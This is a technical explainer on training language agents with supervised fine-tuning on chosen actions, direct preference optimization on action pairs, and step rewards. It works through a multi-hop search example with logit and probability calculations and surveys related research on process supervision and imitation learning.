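# Training language agents on chosen actions, on preferences between actions, and on step rewards

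## Language agents and feedback on single steps

A language agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it writes a command, such as a search query or a call to a software tool. A separate program runs the command, and the model reads the result along with the earlier text before writing its next command. Developers build these agents to answer questions from the web, repair software and operate websites. To train an agent, they need a signal that separates good behaviour from bad, which they can attach to the result of the whole task or to individual steps.

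Feedback on a step marks one action as better than others the agent could have taken at the same moment. It may come from a person, a stronger model or the record of an expert's run. Developers can then raise the probability of the marked action (supervised fine-tuning), raise its probability relative to that of a rejected action (preference training), or turn the feedback into a number and train the agent to score highly (step rewards).

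### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that later work still uses as a baseline. At time *t*, the agent receives an observation, which is the text the environment returns. The state *s<sub>t</sub>* is everything the agent can see at that time, including the task, its past actions and the resulting observations. The agent writes an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, the environment responds with a new observation, and both become part of the next state. The agent may also write out reasoning before it acts, which does not change the environment.

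*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One asks which band a musician had belonged to before Mother Love Bone, given that he died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. A search agent answering it starts with only the question in its state. A sensible first action is to search for Mother Love Bone. The article it retrieves reports that the singer, Andrew Wood, died days before the album's scheduled release, so the state now includes a name that wasn't in the question. A second search, for Wood's earlier bands, retrieves an article on the only album by Malfunkshun, with Wood as lead singer. The third action is to answer "Malfunkshun".

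Each of these actions is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The probability of a whole query is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the state and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \prod_i \pi(a_{t,i} \mid s_t, a_{t,<i})$$

Environments run a command only once the agent has finished writing it, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so any reward for the command comes at its end. A half-written search query, for example, has no effect on its own, which is a good reason to treat the whole step as the unit of decision.

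There is some evidence that the unit matters in practice. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent together with a critic, a model that estimates the final reward from any point in a run. Across 2,048 runs, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates within a run, so the agent's estimated prospects changed mostly from one step to the next. The figure comes from a single training run and a critic that may be wrong, but it is what one would expect if the search results cause most of the changes in the agent's prospects.

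Even when feedback applies to a whole action, training operates on tokens. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Training that raises or lowers the probability of an action therefore acts on each of its tokens, including tokens that a worse action would share.

### Policy, action value and advantage

A policy, written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language agent, the model is the policy.

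The model arrives at these probabilities through logits. A logit is an unrestricted number that the model computes for every token it could write next, and a function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three possible tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If training raises the first logit to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the probabilities become about 84%, 11% and 4%. The other two tokens become less likely even though their logits are the same, because the probabilities must sum to one. The ratio between their two probabilities doesn't change.

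Whether an action is good depends on what follows it. Let *R* be the final result of the task, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three quantities, in the notation that Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, shares with most of this literature, describe the prospects from a state:

- The state value *V*(*s*) is the expected result if the agent carries on from state *s* with its policy.
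- The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected result if the agent first takes action *a* and then carries on with its policy.
- The advantage is the difference, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Suppose the agent has three options at the start of the Mother Love Bone question. It searches for the band with probability 0.5, and then succeeds 80% of the time. It searches for the album with probability 0.3 and succeeds 60% of the time. It answers at once with probability 0.2 and succeeds 10% of the time. The state value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6. The advantage is therefore +0.2 for searching for the band, zero for searching for the album, and −0.5 for answering at once. The average advantage, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is always zero. Advantages also depend on the policy, because a good query has a lower action value for an agent that reads search results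 badly.

### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on individual steps. Outcome feedback usually takes far less work to collect, because a program can compare an answer with a reference or check whether a software test passes.

A single score at the end of a run makes it hard to tell which steps helped and which hurt. Several widely used training methods give every token of a run the same credit. Zhang reports that agent runs often last from 10 to more than 100 turns, so in a failed run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

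*Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how rewarding searches according to the final answer misfires. On the Mother Love Bone question, an agent might search for "Apple release date", get pages about telephones, and still correctly answer "Malfunkshun" because the model learned the fact in its original training. The useless search then earns full reward. Another agent might find both relevant articles but misread the second and wrongly answer "Mother Love Bone", in which case two good searches are treated as failures.

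Both cases are plausible. Yao and colleagues manually checked 50 successful and 50 failed runs of their ReAct agent on HotpotQA. Of the successes, 6% (three runs) relied on invented reasoning or facts. Of the failures, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, but in 29% the agent had given a correct answer that did not match the reference wording. An outcome reward would have punished every step of those runs. The samples are small, and the agent was a prompted 2022 model with no reward to exploit, so the exact percentages may not hold for trained agents.

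More data solves only part of the problem. If the agent tries the same state many times, luck averages out, and a good search that was once followed by a misreading will show a better average than a useless one. But when the model already knows the answer, the useless search leads to success just as often as the good one, so their action values are equal and more runs can't separate them. A preference for the good search then has to come from a judge who looks at the step itself and cares whether the answer is supported by evidence.

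The environments that recur in experiments on agent training differ in how much they report before the end:

- **HotpotQA** poses the multi-article questions described above and scores the final answer against a reference.
- **ALFWorld**, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in the paper *ALFWorld*, sets six types of household task in a text simulation, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge.
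- **WebShop**, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in the paper *WebShop*, is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent searches and clicks to buy what a written request describes and receives one reward between 0 and 1 at the end.
- **ScienceWorld**, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in the paper *ScienceWorld*, contains 30 elementary-science tasks in a text simulator, and its score rises as the agent reaches subgoals.
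- **Tau-bench** puts the agent in the role of a customer-service worker who talks with a simulated customer, calls tools and must follow the company's written rules.

Researchers still use some benchmarks that are old for this field. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, reports tests on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

### From mathematics to agents

Early work on step feedback for language models focused on mathematics, where a reader can check each line of working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared supervising the reasoning with supervising only the final answer on grade-school word problems, treating each line of reasoning as an action. Annotators marked the first line with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a line that the solver would have to undo to reach the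 right solution. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for models that learned from answers alone and 22.3% for models that imitated human solutions. The reasoning behind correct answers differed more. When models were trained directly on final answers, at least 12.4% of the problems they answered correctly had a faulty line of reasoning, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. However, raters disagreed often enough that the ranges around these two figures overlap.

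Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels on single steps and trained a process reward model to predict whether each step is correct. Using this model to pick the best of many candidate solutions gave a correct answer on 78.2% of test problems. In a smaller experiment that held the solutions fixed and varied only the supervision, step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data, probably because step labels identify where a solution went wrong, while a model trained on outcome labels has to infer it. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

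At first, they had people label several alternative continuations at each step. This was cumbersome and many of the alternatives were repetitive, so they switched to labelling whole solutions up to the first error. Only about 5% of the labels come from the early phase, which is closest to what agent researchers now do.

A label can mark a line of algebra as correct or incorrect, but an agent's search query is seldom incorrect in that sense. It is more or less useful, and a poor one often wastes no more than a turn. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same contrast and notes that the quality of an agent's action has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. Search steps are also harder to judge, according to *PRO-Step* (2026), because a judge must check both the reasoning and whether the retrieved passages support it.

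Developers have responded in two ways. One is to replace the human annotator with rollouts. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers let the agent finish the task several times from a given point and average the results to estimate the action value. The other is to ask a judge which of several queries is best, which the judge may be able to answer even without knowing whether a given query is correct.

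### One labelled step and its three forms

The ALFWorld prompt in *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) contains the task, the recent actions and observations, the actions that the environment currently allows, and two candidates for the next step. The model has to choose the better candidate.

Xiong and colleagues built their training data from rankings of this kind. They had an untrained search agent attempt each question several times and kept the runs that ended in the right answer. At each state in those runs, they sampled several candidate actions and had a stronger model, GPT-4o, rank them. GPT-4o was told to rank answering first if the history already supported an answer, and to prefer queries that were precise, relevant and different from earlier ones. It was also told to assume that the agent has no prior knowledge and must rely on what it has retrieved. This addresses lucky guesses,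 because an answer from memory ranks low even when it is right.

Return to the Mother Love Bone question, just after the first search has produced Andrew Wood's name. Four sampled actions might be:

- A: search for "Andrew Wood bands before Mother Love Bone"
- B: search for "Andrew Wood singer biography"
- C: search for "Mother Love Bone" again
- D: answer "Green River"

A judge following these criteria would plausibly rank them in that order, with A and B close together and D, an answer without support, far behind. Developers can store the judgement in three forms.

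| Form | Example of the record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Selected action | In this state, A | B, C and D, and how close B came |
| Preference pair | In this state, A is better than D | B and C, and the size of the gap between A and D |
| Step reward | In this state, A = 0.9, B = 0.8, C = 0.3, D = 0 | The judge's reasons |

Detailed feedback is easy to convert into less detailed feedback, but not the reverse. Anyone with the four numbers can sort the actions into pairs, and anyone with the full ranking can pick out the top action, but the alternatives cannot be recovered from the selected action alone. All six possible pairs together preserve the order of the four actions but not the distances between their scores, so a ranking is not enough to recover the numbers in the last row. Those have to come from a judge who gives scores, from rollouts, or from a reward model fitted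 to the rankings, and each source introduces its own errors.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with feedback in words, describes such conversions as compression. It ranks them by how much of the judge's language survives, with preference pairs at the most compressed end. Ranking them by how many of the judge's rejected actions survive changes the order, because a preference pair keeps one rejected action and a selected action alone keeps none.

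Choosing a training method requires knowing what information each conversion keeps, and whether losing the rest changes what the agent does. An agent that learns only to write A may do well without ever seeing D. But it may also keep answering "Green River" whenever the state looks slightly different, because nothing in its training marked that answer as a mistake.

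## Supervised training on the selected action

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the agent on a set of states, each paired with its selected action *a*⁺. It adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is the training set and 𝔼 is the average over it. The loss for a pair is about 0.1 if the model gives the selected action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

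The formula does not include the alternative actions. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *RAG-Gym*, an earlier version of their paper on supervising search, that SFT "does not explicitly account for unselected actions". The training data contain no information about those actions, but SFT still changes their probabilities because all the probabilities must sum to one.

### What the update does to the alternatives

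To see how, treat each action as a single option with its own logit *z*. The loss for one training pair is then

$$-\log p_{a^+} = -z_{a^+} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the first term is −1 for the logit of the selected action and zero for every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit *z<sub>k</sub>* is the probability *p<sub>k</sub>*. Together they give

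$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = a^+]$$

where the last symbol is 1 for the selected action and 0 for the rest. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. The selected action's logit therefore rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and each alternative's logit falls in proportion to its own probability. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives the same expression for single tokens. It also shows that the loss is convex in the logits, which may help to explain why SFT is usually more stable than reinforcement learning.

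Nothing in the expression refers to how good an alternative is. SFT lowers the alternatives according to how likely they are, whatever their quality.

In the Mother Love Bone example, the agent has just found Andrew Wood's name and has the four options in the table. The action values are the true chances of ending with the right answer. Neither the judge nor the training process has access to them. The judge selects A.

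| Action | Probability | Action value | SFT update to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: precise query ("Andrew Wood bands before Mother Love Bone") | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.70 |
| B: slightly vaguer query ("Andrew Wood singer biography") | 0.40 | 0.75 | −0.40 |
| C: repeated query ("Mother Love Bone") | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| D: guessed answer ("Green River") | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

B's logit falls the most, even though B is nearly as good as A and better than the agent's average of 0.65. The logit of D, the worst action, falls the least.

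If one training step moves the logits by these amounts, the probabilities become about 54%, 24%, 15% and 8%. The update helps, since the agent's expected result rises from 0.65 to 0.69. But B loses 40% of its probability and D only 20%. When the agent does not choose A, it now guesses 17% of the time, up from 14%, and a second update raises this to 19%.

A and B both begin with a search for "Andrew Wood", so training on A also raises the probability of the words they share. This effect is small here because those words were already likely, and most of the update falls on the word where A and B differ. Suppose the agent chooses between searching and answering, then between "Andrew" and "Mother", and then between "bands" and "singer", with separate logits for each choice. One SFT step then lowers the probability of B by 42%, C by 29% and D by 17%.

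These calculations include only the direct effect on the logits. In a real model, all the logits depend on the same parameters, so training on A can also make other actions more or less likely, depending on what the model has learned. If training continues until A has nearly all the probability, the order of the alternatives hardly matters in that state, but it matters more in similar states where A is less probable.

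### Dilution over the tokens of a step

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss of an action as a sum over its tokens. This sum can obscure an error in the part of a step that decides whether it works. For example, the web agent in *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a search tool that takes a query and a year as arguments. Suppose a step that calls this tool is 120 tokens long, including its reasoning. The wrong year could make the search useless, but the year supplies only one of the 120 terms in the loss. A model can reproduce the other 119 tokens, reach a low average loss and still make a call that fails.

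The year's share of the training signal depends on the probabilities the model gives the other correct tokens, because the upward push on each correct token is 1 minus its probability. Suppose the model gives the correct year a probability of 0.5. If it gives the other correct tokens 0.8 on average, the year receives about 2% of the total push. If it gives them 0.99, the year receives about 30%. Dilution is therefore worst when the rest of the step is free text that the agent could word in many ways, and it lessens as the model learns the fixed parts.

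*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, across several environments and model sizes, commands made up less than 16% of the tokens that agents generated, and reasoning made up the rest. Wu and colleagues average their loss over all the tokens that the agent wrote in a run, excluding tool outputs, so reasoning would dominate this kind of loss too.

Averaging over a whole run also gives long actions more weight than short ones. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) measured this in an ALFWorld agent trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of average. Actions of 17 tokens or more had an average weight of up to 1.35, compared with about 0.95 for actions of six tokens or fewer. The difference is modest, but it is unrelated to how much each action matters.

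There is good evidence that some tokens should get more weight than others. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, using tool-use data in which many samples share format markers and stock phrases such as "Based on the user's request". To find this boilerplate automatically, they shuffled the answers among the questions in 1% of the data and fine-tuned a model on the result. Tokens that became easier to predict, even though the questions no longer matched the answers, counted as boilerplate. They then trained the agent with more weight on whichever group of tokens had the higher loss, usually the task-specific group.

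The average score over four benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 59.3 for one model and from 55.4 to 60.0 for another. At least half of each gain came from one benchmark of nested tool calls that differed from the training data, while scores on one of the familiar benchmarks barely changed. The gains also depended on how Ye and colleagues found the boilerplate. When they used hand-written patterns to pick out the format tokens, both models did worse than with ordinary SFT.

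Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, tested importance more directly, in mathematics. They replaced each token of a correct solution with the model's next most likely choices and let the model finish the solution. If every replacement led to a wrong answer, they called the original token critical. Training on the critical tokens alone, less than 12% of the total, beat ordinary SFT for all five models they tried, by 0.5 to 6.4 points on average over eleven benchmarks. However, the method uses information that a selected action doesn't contain, namely what happens when the model writes something else.

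Researchers disagree about which tokens of an agent's step deserve more weight. *AgentTune* (2026) doubles the weight of tool calls, on the grounds that a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose. Ye and colleagues instead suggest that the call can count as boilerplate when it merely copies a tool name and arguments already written in the agent's reasoning. Each position seems reasonable for some agents, since the important tokens are the ones where the agent commits to a choice, which may be in the reasoning or in the call. But doubling the weight of an entire call also doubles the weight of its brackets and quotation marks, so an argument such as a year still counts for no more than they do.

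### Close choices and clear ones

A selected action does not show how close the choice was, so SFT treats close and clear choices alike. Li and colleagues describe several training methods with one formula, in which each action's log probability has a weight. The weight is always 1 in SFT, while in a basic form of reinforcement learning it is the advantage, which is large when an action is much better than the agent's average. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) likewise gives every target token in standard SFT a coefficient of 1.

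If B in the example were worth 0.10 instead of 0.75, choosing A would matter far more, but the SFT update would be the same. *Agentic Critical Training* similarly objects that imitating experts gives the agent no signal about the relative quality of different actions.

This is strictly true only of a single selection. A training set contains many, and their frequencies carry information of their own. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the loss for data in which several outputs occur with different frequencies. If *q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the data in which action *k* is the selected one, the average update to its logit is

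$$q_k - p_k$$

Training stops changing the logits when the agent's probabilities match the shares in the data. Suppose a judge selects A in 55 of a hundred states and B in the other 45, and the states are so similar that the agent treats them alike. If the agent gives B a probability of 0.40, the average update to B's logit is 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05, so SFT now raises B instead of lowering it.

This only works if the judge is inconsistent. A judge who can always tell that A is slightly better will select it every time, and the data will look the same as if B were useless. Even when selections vary, the frequencies show how often the judge preferred each action, which need not match how much better it was. Long histories also rarely repeat exactly, so the agent has to recognise similar states before the frequencies can have any effect.

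### Training on filtered samples

Developers can make the frequencies reflect more of the judge's ranking by sampling several actions from the agent and keeping only the best. Suppose they draw four actions at each visit to the example state, with repeats allowed, and the judge ranks A above B, B above C and C above D. The judge keeps A whenever it appears at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. It keeps B 23% of the time, C just under 1%, and D almost never.

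Another option is to let the agent finish the task and keep the runs that end in the right answer. Each action then appears in the data in proportion to its probability times its action value. The average update to its logit works out as

$$q_k - p_k = \frac{p_k \, A(s,k)}{V(s)}$$

where *A*(*s*, *k*) is the advantage of action *k* and *V*(*s*) is the state value. The table compares the average updates.

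| Data used for SFT in this state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selected every time | +0.70 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| A selected in 55% of cases, B in 45% | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Best of four samples | +0.46 | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| All actions from successful runs | +0.07 | +0.06 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

With the best of four samples, C's logit falls slightly more than B's, although B is twice as likely. The update therefore reflects part of the ranking, but not how far apart the actions are in value. If B were worth 0.45, the judge would keep the same actions and the update would be identical. Keeping successful runs does preserve the gaps in value on average, and it raises A and B almost equally. But it needs enough runs for luck to average out, and it has the same faults as outcome supervision, since it also keeps runs that succeeded through a lucky guess.

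In practice developers combine filters, as Xiong and colleagues did with their rankings and final answers. Wu and colleagues first removed runs with an invalid format, then those with wrong answers, and finally those that were repetitive, strayed from the goal or reasoned badly.

The last of these filters may matter more than it appears. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained software agents on runs that a weaker model began and a stronger one finished, keeping only those whose final code passed the tests. Some of the successful runs still contained long loops, such as a model repeatedly reading a file in small chunks, so the researchers removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

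The filter removed 8.5% of the runs for the smaller agent and 3.6% for the larger one. Without it, the smaller agent resolved 11% of the issues in one set of real software issues, down from 17%, and the larger agent resolved 36.4% of another set, down from 40%. Loops are especially harmful in SFT because each repetition becomes another training example of the same poor action.

### Behavioural cloning and unfamiliar states

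Training a system to copy an expert's actions is much older than language agents, and researchers call it behavioural cloning. An early example is a neural network that steered a van after about five minutes of watching a person drive, described by Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network received a camera image as its input and the driver's steering direction as its target. (The target also gave partial credit to neighbouring directions, which a single selected action does not.)

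Pomerleau noticed that a network trained to copy a good driver gets no examples of returning from the edge of the road, because the driver stays in the middle. He therefore made 14 extra versions of each camera image, shifted sideways as if the van were off-centre, and corrected the steering direction for each. He also noticed that training on a long straight stretch could make the network lose its ability to take curves, much as loops later distorted the training of software agents.

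*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how such errors can grow. Suppose a cloned agent makes a mistake with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each step of a task has a loss between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the agent's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. One early mistake can take the agent to a state that the expert never visited, where its training gives it little guidance and it may keep making mistakes until the end. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the bound is 25, whereas isolated mistakes with a loss of 1 each would add only 0.5 on average.

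That is the worst case, and a search agent's errors probably compound less because it can often recover from a poor query on its next turn. But Lauffer and colleagues found direct evidence of drift in software agents. They compared the histories of two agents cloned from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the stronger model's own histories on ten problems, with 50 runs per model. The difference dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

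Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects labels in the states that the agent itself reaches. The agent attempts the task, an expert marks the right action in each state, and the agent trains on these labels and all earlier ones. If the expert can recover quickly from the agent's mistakes, the agent's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that asking the expert cannot beat cloning in the worst case.

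Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to software agents. At each turn, either the student model or a stronger teacher is randomly chosen to act, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher labels every turn, including those where the student acts. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the smaller student resolved 27.3% of issues after this training, compared with 22.9% after ordinary SFT on the teacher's own runs. For the larger student, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%. With ordinary SFT, the smaller student's choices in states it reached itself first moved closer to the teacher's and then drifted away as training continued, whereas with DAgger they stayed close.

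These gains come from changing which states are in the training data. Each state's label is still a single action with a weight of 1. If a DAgger-trained agent reached the state in the example and the teacher marked A, the update would again lower B more than D.

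## Preferences between two actions in the same state

A preference pair records that a judge preferred action *a*⁺ to action *a*⁻ in state *s*. It includes the rejected action, which supervised fine-tuning leaves out. The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method for single replies to a prompt. For an agent, the state replaces the prompt and the action replaces the reply.

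DPO raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one. Its loss depends on assumptions about how judges choose between two actions and what the agent should maximise.

### From rewards to preferences

The assumption about judges is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. It gives each action a reward *r*, which nobody observes directly, and turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that the judge prefers the first action:

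$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a_1)}}{e^{r(s,a_1)} + e^{r(s,a_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2)\big)$$

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the logistic function. If the two actions have equal rewards, the judge picks each one half the time. If the first action's reward is higher by 1, the judge picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time.

Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two actions' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every reward in a state leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons within a state can't show whether both actions are good or both are bad.

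### Deriving the loss

The second assumption is that the agent should earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. In a given state, it should maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy equals the reference policy π<sub>ref</sub> and positive otherwise. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before preference training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on one action, and that action might have a high reward only by error, because the rewards were fitted only to the actions the judge compared.

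The first step is to find the policy that maximises this expression. Taking out a factor of −β combines the two sums:

$$-\beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}$$

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, *Z*(*s*), turns them into a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

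The expression is now −β times the divergence of π from π\*, plus β log *Z*(*s*), which does not depend on π. The divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. π\* multiplies the reference probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's reward.

In the Mother Love Bone example, suppose the rewards are the action values: 0.80 for the precise query A, 0.75 for the vaguer query B, 0.40 for the repeated query C and 0.30 for the guess D.

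| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 34% | 43% | 15% | 7% |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 55% | 44% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Best policy, β = 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

With β at 1 or 0.1, B gains probability along with A, as it should if B is nearly as good as A. With β at 0.01, even a gap of 0.05 reduces B's probability to almost zero.

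The second step is to turn the formula around. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

Computing *Z*(*s*) would require summing over every action the agent could write. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two actions' rewards, and *Z*(*s*) cancels in that difference because both actions share the same state.

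The last step is to put the agent being trained, π<sub>θ</sub>, in the place of π\* and make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^+,a^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}$$

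The quantity *m* is the margin between the two actions. Training uses only the probabilities that the agent and its frozen copy give to the two actions, so it requires no separate reward model or rollouts.

### What the reference policy and β do

The margin measures how much the agent has changed from the reference policy, not which action it is more likely to take. At the start of training, the two are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of log 2 (about 0.69), even if the agent already takes the preferred action 99% of the time.

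An agent can have a positive DPO margin and still favour the wrong action. If training on "A is better than B" raises A's probability from 30% to 34% and lowers B's from 40% to 36%, the margin is positive because A has gained relative to B, but the agent still chooses B more often.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) observed this in two chat models trained with β = 0.1 in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. On new pairs, the margin had the right sign 72% of the time for one model and 77% for the other. But the models gave the better reply a higher probability than the worse one in only 50% and 46% of pairs, up from 44% for both before training.

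Lowering β to 0.005 raised these last figures to 70% and 68%, but one model then wrote worse replies than at 0.1, and the other broke down altogether. The best replies came at 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, well below the default of 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used. For agents, *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) uses 0.008 and divides it by the square root of the longer action's length in tokens, so that long actions don't dominate.

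### Single pairs in the four-action example

The gradient of the loss for one pair shows what training does to each action:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)\right]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so it raises the log probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−*m*) is one half at the start and shrinks as the margin grows.

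If each action again has its own logit, the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, because the normalising term cancels. The first update therefore raises the logit of *a*⁺ by β/2 times the learning rate, lowers that of *a*⁻ by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

The table gives the first update in units of β/2 and the agent's expected result if one step moves the logits by the amounts shown. The expected result before training is 0.65.

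| Pairs used in this state | A | B | C | D | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.72 |
| A over B | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C over D | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| All six pairs, averaged | +0.50 | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 | 0.70 |

Training on the pair A over D leaves the logits of B and C unchanged because the loss does not depend on them. Their probabilities fall a little because A takes up more of the total, but B remains exactly twice as likely as C. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the same point about good responses missing from the pairs, since no term in the loss raises their probability.

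The pairs A over B and A over D produce updates of the same size, although A is better than B by only 0.05 and better than D by 0.50. A single pair records which action is better but not by how much, so the statement by Xiong and colleagues that DPO "captures nuanced preferences" is true only of the order of the two actions.

The pair C over D is correct, but training on it with DPO lowers the expected result from 0.65 to 0.60. This happens because both actions are worse than the agent's average, and C takes probability from A and B as well as from D. If a judge sees only C and D and selects C, an SFT step on C also lowers the expected result, to 0.57. DPO lowers it less here because it doesn't push down the logits of A and B.

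Training on all six pairs recovers the judge's order. Rafailov and colleagues used all six pairs from four sampled replies in one of their experiments. B now rises, whereas SFT on A lowers B more than any other action. The spacing is still wrong, because the updates for A and B differ by as much as those for B and C.

Repeated judgements can restore some of the missing information, but only if the judges sometimes disagree, as with SFT. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the action values as rewards. They then prefer A to B 51% of the time and A to D 62% of the time. Opposite judgements partly cancel, so the average first update to A is 0.02 for comparisons with B and 0.24 for comparisons with D. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the update to an action is proportional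 to the gap between how often it wins its comparisons and how often the current model implies it should.

Kim and colleagues also show that policies with very different behaviour can have the same DPO loss. For the pair A over D, the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and D. An agent that chooses A 60% of the time and D 0.2% of the time has the same loss as one that chooses A 6% of the time, D 0.02% of the time and C almost always. The second agent would succeed only 42% of the time.

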